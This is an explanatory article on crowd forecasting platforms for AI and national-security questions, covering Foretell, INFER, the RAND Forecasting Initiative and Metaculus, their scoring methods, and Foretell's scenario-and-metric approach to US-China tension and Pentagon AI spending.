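# Crowd forecasting on AI and national security: Foretell, INFER, Metaculus and similar platforms

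## How the platforms work and who ran them

Crowd forecasting means asking many people how likely a future event is and combining their probabilities into one number. Most forecasters are volunteers who sign up on a website, choose the questions that interest them and revise their answers as news comes in. Since 2020 several platforms have used this method for questions about technology and national security, such as how much the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) will spend on AI and whether the US government will tighten its controls on chip exports. Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative were one programme that moved between three research institutions from 2020 to 2026. Metaculus, a public site that covers a much wider range of subjects, has asked its users similar questions.

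Governments have reason to be interested in these platforms because numerical forecasts are less ambiguous than the words analysts usually use to describe the future. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that funded part of this work under its former name, Open Philanthropy, points out that "probably" may mean 60 percent or 90. Numerical forecasts also let anyone check afterwards how good the forecaster was, provided the question is written carefully enough to have an answer.

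### From question to score

A forecast question needs a closing date and an answer that outsiders can verify. In the winter of 2025–26, for example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative was asking whether any national government would publicly declare by 31 July 2026 that its country had achieved artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work). One participant's *Forecasted Questions* page on the platform showed a forecast of 5 percent from that participant and 1 percent from the crowd.

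Under each question, the platform explained how it would judge the answer. The official settlement of a question is called its resolution, and the dataset, document or announcement that decides it is the resolution source. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), many questions pointed to an authoritative database, while others needed rules for borderline cases, and the staff kept sole discretion over the final answer. Someone needs that discretion because a rule written a year earlier may not fit what happens. For example, a minister may boast of artificial general intelligence at a trade fair, or a state laboratory may make the announcement instead of the government. When the wording or the data fails altogether, a platform can void the question, which cancels it and leaves its forecasts unscored.

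Participants entered a probability from 0 to 100 percent and a rationale, a short explanation that showed some outside research. The programme passed the rationales on to government readers in regular reports, so it barred people from pasting in text from ChatGPT or similar tools without credit and without analysis of their own. Participants could not delete a forecast but could submit a new one, and only the last forecast of each day counted towards the score. The staff asked for updates several times a month because, in their experience, the most accurate forecasters revise more often than average.

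The crowd forecast combines all current individual forecasts. The RAND programme started with the plain mean and planned to give more weight later to people with better records. On a yes/no question, the result is a single probability. Questions about quantities divide the range of possible answers into bins, each with its own probability. When Good Judgment Open, another public platform, asked how many passengers US airport security would screen over Thanksgiving 2025, the crowd's final forecast gave a 1 percent chance of fewer than 23.8 million and a 6 percent chance for the next bin up. The true figure was well above both bins, between 25.6 and 26.2 million.

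Platforms score forecasts once a question resolves. The Brier score, which weather forecasters also use, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it does not (0.7 squared). Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* demonstrates with a simulated forecaster, so 0.25 is a fair baseline for knowing nothing. Some platforms add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles these scores to 0.18, 0.98 and 0.50. Published Brier scores are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same version.

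The 0.49 looks terrible, but it does not show that 70 percent was a bad forecast. Events with a true chance of 70 percent fail to happen three times in ten. Over a long run of them, a forecaster who always says 70 percent averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. More generally, if the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only when q equals p, so exaggerating worsens the expected score. Saying 90 percent about a 70 percent event, for example, raises it from 0.21 to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The forecaster can't change the second term, which is largest for toss-ups and close to zero for near-certainties, so a person who answers only easy questions can get very good Brier scores without any particular skill.

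The relative Brier score is meant to deal with this by comparing a forecaster with the crowd on the same question. In its simplest form, it is the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's, so a negative number means the forecaster did better than the crowd. If the crowd forecast 60 percent for both of the events above, its Brier scores were 0.16 for the event that happened and 0.36 for the one that did not. The forecaster at 70 percent then gets relative scores of −0.07 and +0.13.

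Scores vary a good deal from question to question. One political scientist's record on the RAND Forecasting Initiative includes −0.396 for a question about coups in Africa in 2025 and −0.204 for one about the US Space Force's budget, both much better than the crowd. On whether the United States would bring in new or wider controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights in 2025, the score was +0.005, so the forecaster and the crowd must have made nearly the same forecasts. A single score is weak evidence of skill, which *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines for tournaments as strong relative performance that holds up across many questions, where luck counts for less.

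Participants who join a question in its last week, when the answer is nearly obvious, also have an easier task than those who forecast from the start. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments*, argued that existing measures focus on accuracy and take too little account of when a forecast was made. They tried to improve the Accuracy Score used by Cultivate Labs, the software company behind both Good Judgment Open and the RAND platform. RAND staff used "Accuracy Score" and "relative Brier score" interchangeably. Timing matters for policy questions because a warning is most useful when it comes early.

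### Why averaging helps, and what ACE established

Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 50, 70 and 90 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.117. The mean of their forecasts is 70 percent, which scores 0.09. The Brier score of the mean always equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts, here about 0.027, so the combined forecast beats the average score whenever people disagree. It may still do worse than the best individual, here the person at 90 percent, but nobody knows in advance who that will be. Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that everybody shares. If all three had relied on the same false news report, the mean would have been wrong too. Himmelstein (2021) describes the wisdom of crowds as a tendency of averages to be more accurate than individual members.

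Much of the evidence that crowd forecasting works on world politics comes from research that US intelligence agencies funded. In 2010 the agencies' research funder, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), announced the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. Its tournament began in September 2011, with teams of researchers competing to produce the most accurate probabilities on geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It is known for its "superforecasters", volunteers who stayed near the top year after year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* reports that the first tournaments also showed that basic training against common biases improved accuracy beyond the gain from pooling forecasts.

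*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compares polls, in which people state probabilities, with markets, in which they trade on outcomes, over three seasons when both ran in parallel. Polls and markets were equally good at identifying elite forecasters, so an organiser can move the highest earners from a market to a poll and expect them to keep doing well.

In ACE, IARPA wanted to know how accurate crowds were, so the organisers posed many questions in quick succession over fairly short periods and favoured ones that were easy to write and resolve. The Federation of American Scientists believes this made the questions less relevant to policy.

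### Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and the prediction markets

The company that grew out of the winning ACE team runs Good Judgment Open. Volunteers compete for rank, and the best may become professional Superforecasters. The company groups the questions into challenges, some of which it has run with *The Economist*. The platform's list for 2026 includes global armed conflict, sports and film awards.

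Metaculus also awards points, but it calculates them from the logarithm of the probability. In Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 50 percent is the baseline and earns 0 points, while a perfect forecast earns 100. A 70 percent forecast earns about 49 points if the event happens and loses about 74 if it does not. A forecaster who is nearly certain of the wrong answer can lose 897 points. Metaculus therefore penalizes false certainty far more harshly than the single-gap version of the Brier score, where a 70 percent forecast scores 0.49 if the event does not happen and the worst possible score is 1, only about twice as much.

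Members of the public have more influence over the questions on Metaculus. For a 2026 contest with Metaculus, the blog Astral Codex Ten asked readers for question ideas in *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* and offered prizes to the ten best contributors. The previous year's contest had drawn more than 4,500 forecasters to 33 questions. Metaculus also selects a small group of pro forecasters for their strong accuracy records and has them compete against AI systems. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a contest between ten of these forecasters and the ten best bots was too close to call.

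On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders use money instead of points to buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays a dollar, a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70 percent. The firms generally decide which contracts to list, based partly on what people want to trade. *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on the play-money site Manifold, puts monthly volume at each firm in the tens of billions of dollars. The writer complains that much of it is bets on basketball players' statistics and five-minute movements in the price of bitcoin.

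A question about a line in a defence budget is unlikely to attract much trading, and a price based on only a few orders is unreliable. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker for such thin markets. It is a program that always stands ready to trade at some price. The results in *Crowd Prediction Systems* support the reasoning behind it. Foretell and its successors always used polls, which avoid the problem because each participant can simply state a number.

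### From Foretell to RAND

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, launched Foretell as a pilot project on 8 June 2020. A few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, experts were making striking and sometimes contradictory predictions about relations with China, globalisation and surveillance. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) proposed making such broad claims more useful by tying them to events that people could forecast over the next three to 18 months. CSET's analysts and outside experts supplied the broad themes. Anyone who registered could forecast, and outsiders could also suggest questions.

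In January 2022 the University of Maryland took over. Its Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) ran the new programme, INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk), with Cultivate Labs. Open Philanthropy provided the seed money, recommending a grant of $7,993,780 over two years for two forecasting platforms in a project under Adam Russell, ARLIS's chief scientist. In Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd*, Russell said INFER would give federal agencies forecasts about American competitiveness in technology, especially AI, and would study how to get such forecasts from engaged people with little training in the subject. He believed that governments need experts to explain technical matters, but that expertise is a poor guide to who will forecast accurately.

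The early questions ranged from the price of aluminium to which semiconductor company would have the highest revenue. INFER paid its pro forecasters a few hundred dollars a month. By 2023 it had 85 pro forecasters from 26 countries, and its participants forecast on 115 questions that year. INFER also hoped to open sites on classified government networks, but according to the programme's own history, this was still only a goal when its ownership next changed.

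RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, took the lead in February 2024. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) announced the new name on 9 February, and RAND formally launched the initiative that September, with Cultivate Labs still running the platform. RAND's analysts now forecast alongside the public. The crowd and the experts overlapped more than Russell's remarks might suggest. Lennart Heim, whom RAND interviewed in *Forecasting Like a Pro*, was both a RAND scientist studying the computing power behind advanced AI and one of the platform's pros. RAND hired six other pros to work directly with its analysts as mentors. In a May 2025 brochure, RAND (2025) still said it aimed to build the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions.

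The programme has since ended. In early February 2026 the RAND Forecasting Initiative still had live questions running into the summer, including one on Chinese military exercises near Taiwan up to 31 July. Stored copies of the site suggest that the programme closed between March and August. The initiative announced the closure on its front page without giving a date or reason. The site is now a read-only archive of 298 scored questions and the forecasters' rankings. RAND still listed Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo as the initiative's directors in late July, but it may simply not have updated the list.

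During the same months, on 30 March 2026, Coefficient Giving stopped operating its Forecasting Fund. RAND names Coefficient Giving among the donors to the division that housed the initiative, but that is thin evidence of a connection. The foundation's notice did not mention RAND, and it continues to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds.

The closure of the RAND Forecasting Initiative most affected questions with a long horizon, the time between a forecast and the date on which its answer is known. In January 2026 the platform had a question open on whether China would have another military base in Africa, besides Djibouti, built or under construction by 1 January 2027. The crowd put the probability at 16 percent. The platform shut before that date, and closing early left its record with a larger share of short-horizon questions than its designers intended.

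### Who used the forecasts

INFER named the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the State Department among the bodies it supported. From this we know who the customers were, but little about how they used the product. There is better evidence about particular pieces of work, though nearly all of it comes from the programme's own annual reviews.

*Looking back* (INFER, 2023) describes workshops where experts from inside and outside US intelligence and defence broke down two subjects, Iran's nuclear capabilities and its influence on armed groups in the region, into questions a crowd could forecast. INFER then sent periodic reports to government analysts, and did similar work on possible disruptions to semiconductor supply. It also put questions about AI and misinformation to its own crowd and to people attending the Phoenix Challenge, a Pentagon-funded seminar for senior officials and policy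 experts. The two groups differed sharply over the immediate risks, and the seminar's attendees discussed the difference.

Britain had its own programme, Cosmic Bazaar, run by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that oversees analytical standards across UK intelligence. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Blog* still carries the February 2023 announcement of Cosmic Bazaar's collaboration with INFER. The partners posted the same questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet to both communities. In its review, INFER reported gaining "comparative insight" from the exercise but gave none of the numbers.

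After the move, RAND's researchers became customers as well. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) describes a team that was studying whether China could build advanced lithography tools, the machines that print circuits onto chips, and comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. Another team gathered forecasts on Russian disinformation ahead of the 2025 German elections. An unnamed US government stakeholder asked for predictions on hotspots including the South China Sea and Syria, and on China's AI technology.

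Officials requested and received forecasts, and researchers worked with them, but the claims of impact go further. INFER wrote of informing intelligence analysis and policy decisions, and RAND used the word "impact" in the title of its review. RAND's examples, however, are largely about future uses. One researcher expected the results to help inform policy proposals, and another planned to use them in commentaries. Neither review identifies a decision that a forecast changed.

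The essay *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence of results, have spent close to $100 million on forecasting. It argues that this much money should by now have produced visibly better decisions. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods and has received large grants from such donors, replied that forecasts have informed some very important decisions but that many of the details must stay confidential. The reply also compared forecasting to think-tank research, whose benefits are just as diffuse and hard to measure.

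The comparison is reasonable, and confidentiality constrains anyone who works with intelligence agencies. It may explain why evidence of impact is missing, but without that evidence the public case that Foretell, INFER and the RAND initiative had an impact remains weak.

In a memo for the administration that took office in January 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington science policy organisation, argued that attempts to bring probabilities and forecasting training into intelligence analysis had failed largely because of internal politics, and that leaders had given busy analysts too little incentive to take part. It proposed a new programme under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to be run by a federally funded research centre. Officials from bodies such as the National Security Council and the Pentagon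 would help write the questions, and the forecasts would appear in regular intelligence briefings alongside the usual written assessments. Policymakers would have a simple procedure for requesting a forecast, and a formal review would track how forecasts affected decisions and what resulted.

That review is the most valuable part of the plan because it would produce the evidence that INFER and RAND never published. The memo overstates the accuracy of crowd forecasts when it describes them as more accurate than any individual forecaster. Averaging does not guarantee that, and RAND paid its pros because they tended to beat the crowd.

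The Federation also wanted any new programme to complement traditional analysis, not replace it, and RAND's researchers have taken the same position. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) explained to government analysts how forecasting could fit into techniques they already use, such as scenario planning. It appeared on 11 May 2026, around the time the platform was closing. The Federation had suggested that its programme could be hosted by a national security centre at the research organisation MITRE or by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which no longer exists.

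## Breaking a strategic question into measurable trends

Government customers of these platforms mostly want answers to questions that can't be settled on a fixed date, such as what China intends or whether an alliance will hold. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) pointed out in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* that the precise wording needed to resolve a question rigorously also rules out the big questions.

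In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) say that a forecasting question must pass a "clairvoyance test". A true clairvoyant must be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not. Forecasters can likewise estimate the chance that a skirmish with the Chinese navy will kill at least two Americans by 31 December, but not the chance that China will threaten US interests in the coming decades, because nobody can define the threat or the interests exactly.

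Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, had called this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. He acknowledged that critics liken forecasting tournaments to the drunk who looks for lost keys under the street lamp because the light is better there.

### Clusters of short-term questions

Tetlock's remedy was to ask many small questions that bear on the same large one. To judge whether China is becoming more aggressive, he suggested asking whether it would try to block US naval forces in part of the western Pacific, clash with Japan around disputed islands or move against the Philippines at Second Thomas Shoal. Other questions could cover fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. Any one of these events would prove little about Chinese intentions, but each should slightly change the estimated probability that China is becoming more aggressive.

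The reasoning follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief on new evidence. Tetlock proposed estimating how likely each event would be if one view were right, and how likely if a rival view were right. Suppose an analyst sees a 50 percent chance that China is becoming more aggressive. The analyst puts the chance of a clash with Japan this year at 30 percent if China is becoming more aggressive and 10 percent if it is not. A clash would raise the analyst's probability of growing aggression from 50 to 75 percent, and a year without one would lower it to about 44 percent. A crowd forecast has a weaker effect because the event has not happened yet. The analyst's own figures imply a 20 percent chance of a clash. If the crowd forecasts 30 percent and the analyst accepts that, the probability of growing aggression rises only to 53 percent.

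A forecast on one question therefore provides little evidence about a strategic question, and forecasts on ten questions that all depend on the same cause provide little more. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend choosing questions for their diversity as well as their diagnostic value. Their example starts from "Triumphant China", one of four scenarios for 2050 in a RAND study of Chinese strategy. Their questions include whether China will control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020; whether China's economy will grow by more than 10 percent in 2023; and when China's global television network will overtake Voice of America among African viewers. A rise from 10 to 20 percent in the forecast for Itu Aba would be useful to the US Navy on its own. If all the forecasts moved in the same direction, the US government might want to rethink its strategy.

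The questions in a cluster can also resolve in ways that point to different answers. A Tetlock slide in *How much better can we get* shows a cluster on whether AI would drive a fourth industrial revolution. It includes whether the program AlphaGo would beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and whether half of all accounting jobs would be automated by 2020. AlphaGo won, but most accountants kept their jobs. Two observers could draw opposite conclusions from these results if no likelihoods had been written down beforehand.

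At the 2015 class, the political scientist Margaret Levi said that each Chinese move might be a response to particular circumstances, and that together the moves might not show that China was becoming more aggressive. Tetlock agreed that they might not, but replied that the cluster shifts a debate toward one side or the other. That is a fair reply if the two sides have agreed in advance which answers would change their minds, as Tetlock wanted rival commentators to do. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which Tetlock co-wrote, says that short-run events help only if they are precursors of the thing people care about.

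### Foretell's three worlds for 2025

Foretell put a simpler version of this idea into practice. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) explained the method with a worked case in *Future Indices*, a short CSET brief. They began with scenarios, which describe what the policy environment might look like in three to seven years. They broke each scenario into predictors, which are trends that should appear beforehand. They then found metrics, which are measurable quantities or events that stand in for a predictor and that a crowd can forecast. CSET wanted several metrics for each predictor because, as it acknowledged at the launch, no single metric fully captures a trend such as "increasing US-China tensions".

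The scenarios came from crossing two uncertainties, the level of US-China tension and the fortunes of the AI industry. Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, had described them that June:

- **Domestic & Securitized** combines high tension with a weak AI industry. The world economy has not recovered from the pandemic, the American and Chinese economies have almost completely separated, and private money for speculative AI research has dried up while defence funding has grown.
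- **Virtually Integrated** combines low tension with a strong industry. Economic interests have calmed relations with China, and technology companies hire remote staff all over the world.
- **Tense Economic-Security Balance** combines high tension with a strong industry. Companies want foreign talent and free trade, the government wants security, and the conflict between them dominates American politics.

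Page and colleagues left out the remaining combination, low tension and a weak AI industry, because they considered it unlikely after consulting experts. Aiken and Page had given a different reason: its most probable cause would be an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, after which AI would matter less to security.

Each world calls for different policies. Export controls, for example, play a different role if the AI industry is spread across borders, and a remote workforce changes what immigration policy can achieve. Governments can hedge against all three worlds, but hedging is expensive, so the relative likelihoods matter.

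The brief used eleven metrics grouped under five predictors. In the table below, a positive number means the crowd expected the predictor to rise faster than its past trend. The last three columns show the direction each scenario requires.

| Predictor | Crowd's departure from trend | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | 0.6 | Rising | Falling | Rising |
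| Pentagon investment in AI research | 0.2 | Rising | Falling | Rising |
| Commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | Falling | Rising | Rising |
| Skilled-labour migration | −0.3 | Falling | Rising | Not used |
| Remote tech economy | 5.2 | Stable or falling | Rising | Not used |

Page and colleagues judged the two high-tension scenarios to be nearly equally likely. US-China tension and Pentagon investment both counted against the third scenario, Virtually Integrated. Only commercial investment distinguished between the other two, because both require the same trends in US-China tension and Pentagon investment.

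### How trend departure works

The numbers in the table are trend departures, which measure how surprising a value would be to somebody who knew only the metric's history. Foretell first extended the past data with exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method that gives recent observations more weight and continues their trend. The method produces a projected value and a 95 percent confidence interval around it. The crowd, at that time about 1,000 registered forecasters and mostly graduate students, saw the same history and made its own forecast. Then:

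trend departure = (value − projected value) ÷ width of the 95 percent confidence interval

The value can be the crowd forecast or, once the question resolves, the actual figure. Dividing by the width of the interval makes steady and volatile metrics comparable, since a $50 billion miss is more remarkable in a series that varies little.

CSET later worked through the example of US-China trade in 2020. The projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion.

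- Forecast departure: (510 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.8
- Actual departure: (560 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.5
- Crowd error: the gap between the two, or 0.3

The projection's error was 0.5, so the crowd's forecast was closer, although the crowd expected trade to fall further below trend than it did. The crowd was also more accurate than the projections on average across the first 16 metrics to resolve.

The interval extends half its width on either side of the projection, so a departure of 0.5 is at its edge. Under the statistical model, only one value in twenty should fall that far from the projection or further. CSET classed departures below 0.3 as none, those from 0.3 to 1 as moderate and those above 1 as large, and acknowledged that it had chosen these boundaries arbitrarily.

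Forecasters on the trade question also had data for part of the year they were predicting. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2020) reported that trade in goods for January to July had come to $280 billion. The graph of past values left those months out, but the text included the figure, and the question stayed open until 28 September. At the same monthly pace, the year would have ended at $480 billion. Part of the crowd's advantage over the projection may therefore have come from this simple calculation rather than from foresight.

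Trend departure measures distance from the old trend, not the direction of change. In the October brief, the crowd expected trade to rise from $491 billion in 2020 to $505 billion in 2021. The 2021 forecast still counted as 0.9 towards rising tension, because the projection for that year was $142 billion higher. A shock also makes the measure less sensitive afterwards, which is a weakness in a system meant to warn policymakers of continuing deterioration. In 2019 trade fell $109 billion below its projection, a departure of 1.5, since the interval was only $71 billion wide. The 2019 figure then became part of the historical data and helped widen the interval for 2021 to $156 billion, so a larger gap in dollars produced a smaller departure.

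### Averages and weights

To get from metrics to a predictor, Page and colleagues took a simple average, with the signs arranged so that positive always meant more tension. The four metrics for US-China tension were trade (0.9), visas for highly accomplished Chinese nationals (1.1), unfavourable American opinion of China (0.5) and Chinese flights that led Japan to send up fighters (0). They average 0.625, which the brief rounds to 0.6. If an analyst thinks trade especially important and the flights unimportant, the weights might be 50 percent for trade, 10 percent for the flights and 20 percent for each of the others:

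0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.77

The brief's weights give a result of 0.8. Someone with the opposite opinion, who gave the flights 50 percent and trade 10 percent, would get 0.4. No set of weights can make the result negative, because none of the four metrics is below zero, but the size of the departure depends heavily on the weights, which the crowd didn't choose.

Weighting the metrics equally is also a judgement. It assumes that every metric is equally good evidence of tension, and that one interval's width of change in visas means as much as one in trade. It also makes the result depend on which metrics are listed, since a second trade metric would double the influence of trade without adding much information. Aiken and Page's original list for tension included bans on particular companies, a trade truce and territorial conflicts, all arguably more direct signs than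 visa counts. The brief used only a sample of the metrics, but these would have been hard to include anyway. A ban on a single company has no past series to project, so the method favours metrics with historical data over ones that may be better evidence of tension.

Page and colleagues chose not to average the predictors again into a score for each scenario. They wrote that with so few metrics, a second level of quantification would magnify errors in selection and weighting without adding any insight to offset them. Their own results support this concern. If each predictor's departure is counted as positive where it fits a scenario and negative where it contradicts it, the averages are −0.9 for Domestic & Securitized, 0.3 for Tense Economic-Security Balance and 0.9 for Virtually Integrated. Virtually Integrated, the scenario they thought least likely, scores highest by a wide margin, but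 it comes last if the remote jobs metric is removed.

### Metrics that miss their concept

O visas go to people with extraordinary ability in fields such as science and business, and to their assistants and families. Foretell treated a fall in the number or share going to Chinese nationals as a sign of tension. Page (2020), in *Forecasting the Election's Effect on "Extraordinary" Chinese Talent in the United States*, reported that O visas for Chinese nationals fell by about 60 percent in the 2020 fiscal year, from 1,758 to 688, but that O visas overall fell by half. Page suspected that the pandemic explained much of the overall fall and that tension contributed to the extra Chinese decline, so Foretell asked about the Chinese share, which had fallen from 5.5 to 4.3 percent.

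Using the share was an improvement, but it removes only the part of the pandemic's effect that was the same for every country. If consulates in China closed earlier or for longer than others, the share would fall without any change in relations. The crowd also had trouble forecasting the metric. Foretell asked what share of O-1 visas, the category for the talented people themselves, would go to Chinese nationals in the third quarter of 2020. The share was below 2 percent, an outcome the crowd had given a 12 percent chance, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of O-1 visas will go to Chinese nationals* (2020).

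Later figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that the share tracks tension. Chinese nationals received 1,476 O-1 visas in fiscal year 2024, according to USAFacts' *What is a visa?*. British nationals received 2,691, or 13.8 percent of the total, so the Chinese share was roughly 7.6 percent. This is higher than the 5.5 percent of 2019, although the comparison is rough because the older figure covers all O visas. Under Foretell's interpretation, the increase would suggest that relations had improved since 2019, even though the United States had spent the two years before 2024 restricting China's access to advanced chips.

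A different problem with the Japanese metric is that it can rise for reasons that don't involve Washington. Foretell counted the sorties that Japan's air force flew against Chinese aircraft. On its question page, archived by the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020), Foretell said the flights reflected tension between China and Japan and how aggressive Chinese foreign policy was. An earlier spike, in 2016, coincided with a Japanese plan to revise the constitution. The count also doesn't measure how serious each encounter was, so a dangerous one counts the same as a routine one. In December 2025, for example, Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026) reported that fighters from a Chinese aircraft carrier had intermittently directed their radar at Japanese F-15s.

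### The pandemic and the 5.2

The remote-work metric was the share of software engineering job advertisements that allowed remote work, in six countries covered by the labour-market data company Burning Glass. Its departure of 5.2 was almost five times the next largest in the brief. When a metric has been steady for years, its confidence interval is narrow, so a sudden jump can produce a very large departure. The figure was a sound measure of surprise, but it was already common knowledge that the pandemic had sent software engineers home. The important question for 2025 was whether they would stay there, which could not be determined from the size of the initial jump.

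Foretell later voided the question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of software engineer job postings* (2020) records that staff had given the share for the third quarter of 2020 as 11.6 percent when it was 8.4, and that they expected the mistake to have pushed forecasts far too high. The error did not cause the 5.2, however, because staff posted the wrong figure on 20 October, a day after the date that Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) had announced for the brief.

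The crowd's record on the other versions of this question was mixed. Its forecast for the third quarter of 2020 was too high, with a 57 percent chance of a share above 9 percent, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive. When Foretell asked again about the third quarter of 2021, the crowd favoured a range of 7 to 9.5 percent. The answer was between 9.5 and 12 percent, a range to which the crowd's final forecast gave a 20 percent chance, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

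The pandemic also reduced trade and visas, so a single cause was moving several supposedly separate metrics. The diversity of metrics in a cluster was supposed to protect against this. The 0.6 for US-China tension therefore partly measures closed borders and disrupted shipping.

### What 2025 came to resemble

On the two main uncertainties, 2025 looked most like the Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario. The AI industry was booming. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in April 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent before agreeing to a truce in May. In the scenario, the trade-off between security and privacy also reshaped American party politics, which did not happen in 2025.

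Five years earlier, Page and colleagues had this world among the two they thought most likely, and they were right that events were moving away from Virtually Integrated. But the crowd's forecasts did little to show which of the two high-tension worlds would arrive. That depended on commercial AI investment, where the departure was 0.2, which CSET's later labels would class as no departure. The three metrics for investment were the revenue of the largest technology companies, fundraising by private ones and advertisements for machine-learning jobs. The forecasts covered 18 months at most, too short a period to include the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which set off much of the boom. Foretell would have had to keep reissuing the questions for years to catch it. Three of the eight predictors for the world that arrived, including public interest in automation, had no metric in June 2020,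 only a note asking readers for suggestions.

Americans still worked remotely for about a quarter of full working days in 2025, though Indeed Hiring Lab, the jobs site's research arm, found that the share of software vacancies offering remote work fell between October 2023 and October 2024. The strongest departure in the brief therefore pointed to a lasting change, but that change belonged to the scenario that did not happen.

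### Sensitivity, manipulation and later versions

Page and colleagues expected critics to say that their results depended on technical choices, such as the smoothing algorithm and the way they standardised departures. They published the data and the model and invited others to improve them. They also argued that the method was meant to detect only big changes, which should appear under any reasonable choice. The trade figures partly support this argument. In the brief, the crowd's forecast for 2020 was $131 billion below the projection, and in CSET's later analysis it was $125 billion below. But the argument does not cover small departures, and only two of the brief's eleven metrics had departures above 1. The brief's case for the high-tension worlds rested partly on a departure of only 0.2, for Pentagon investment.

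The authors said less about manipulation. A forecaster who wanted tighter immigration rules, for example, could report false numbers to make the corresponding scenario look likelier. The authors accepted that this would undermine the system, but thought the risk was best handled in concrete cases and was not large enough in the abstract to outweigh the benefits. Scoring discourages lying only among people who care about their scores. The crowds were also small, with 48 forecasters on the 2020 trade question. If ten of them had each lowered their estimate by $100 billion, a simple average would have fallen by about $21 billion, or 0.14 on the trend-departure scale, which is small relative to a departure of 5.2 but large relative to one of 0.2.

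Foretell's successors still broke strategic questions into parts but relied more on judgement to combine the forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) divides a strategic issue into drivers, sub-drivers and "signals", the equivalent of metrics. Managers, data analysts and subject experts then help interpret the forecasts as a whole, and the result may be an index, a report or a dashboard. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman present the latest version in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (2026), a joint paper by RAND and Metaculus. They select questions by value of information, meaning how much the answer would change the overall view, and revisit the scenarios when an answer contradicts a key assumption. By that standard, Foretell's questions on US-China tension were useful for testing the Virtually Integrated scenario, but choosing between the other two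 scenarios required more and better questions about the AI industry.

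## Questions on Pentagon AI spending

In Foretell's October 2020 brief, Page and colleagues calculated the departure of 0.2 for Pentagon investment in AI research by averaging two crowd forecasts for the second half of 2020, 0.4 for research contracts and 0 for grants. Before asking forecasters about contracts and grants, Foretell had to decide what counted as spending on AI.

### What counted

The Pentagon's budget requests and spending records categorize spending differently. The requests separate research and development from procurement (the purchase of finished systems) and group grants and contracts together under research. The records, kept mainly in a government database called the Federal Procurement Data System, separate grants from contracts but not research from procurement. Foretell needed data on actual spending to resolve its questions, so it used the records' categories and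 asked about contracts and grants separately.

Foretell relied on Bloomberg Government, a commercial service that sorts the government's contract transactions into markets, for its contract data. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020) counted a contract if Bloomberg Government had placed it in the "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" market and it carried a product code for research and development. An AI tool that the Pentagon bought ready-made would normally lack the research code and so would not count. An AI component inside a large aircraft or missile contract counted only if Bloomberg Government had put that contract in its AI market, and Foretell did not explain how the company decided which contracts belonged there.

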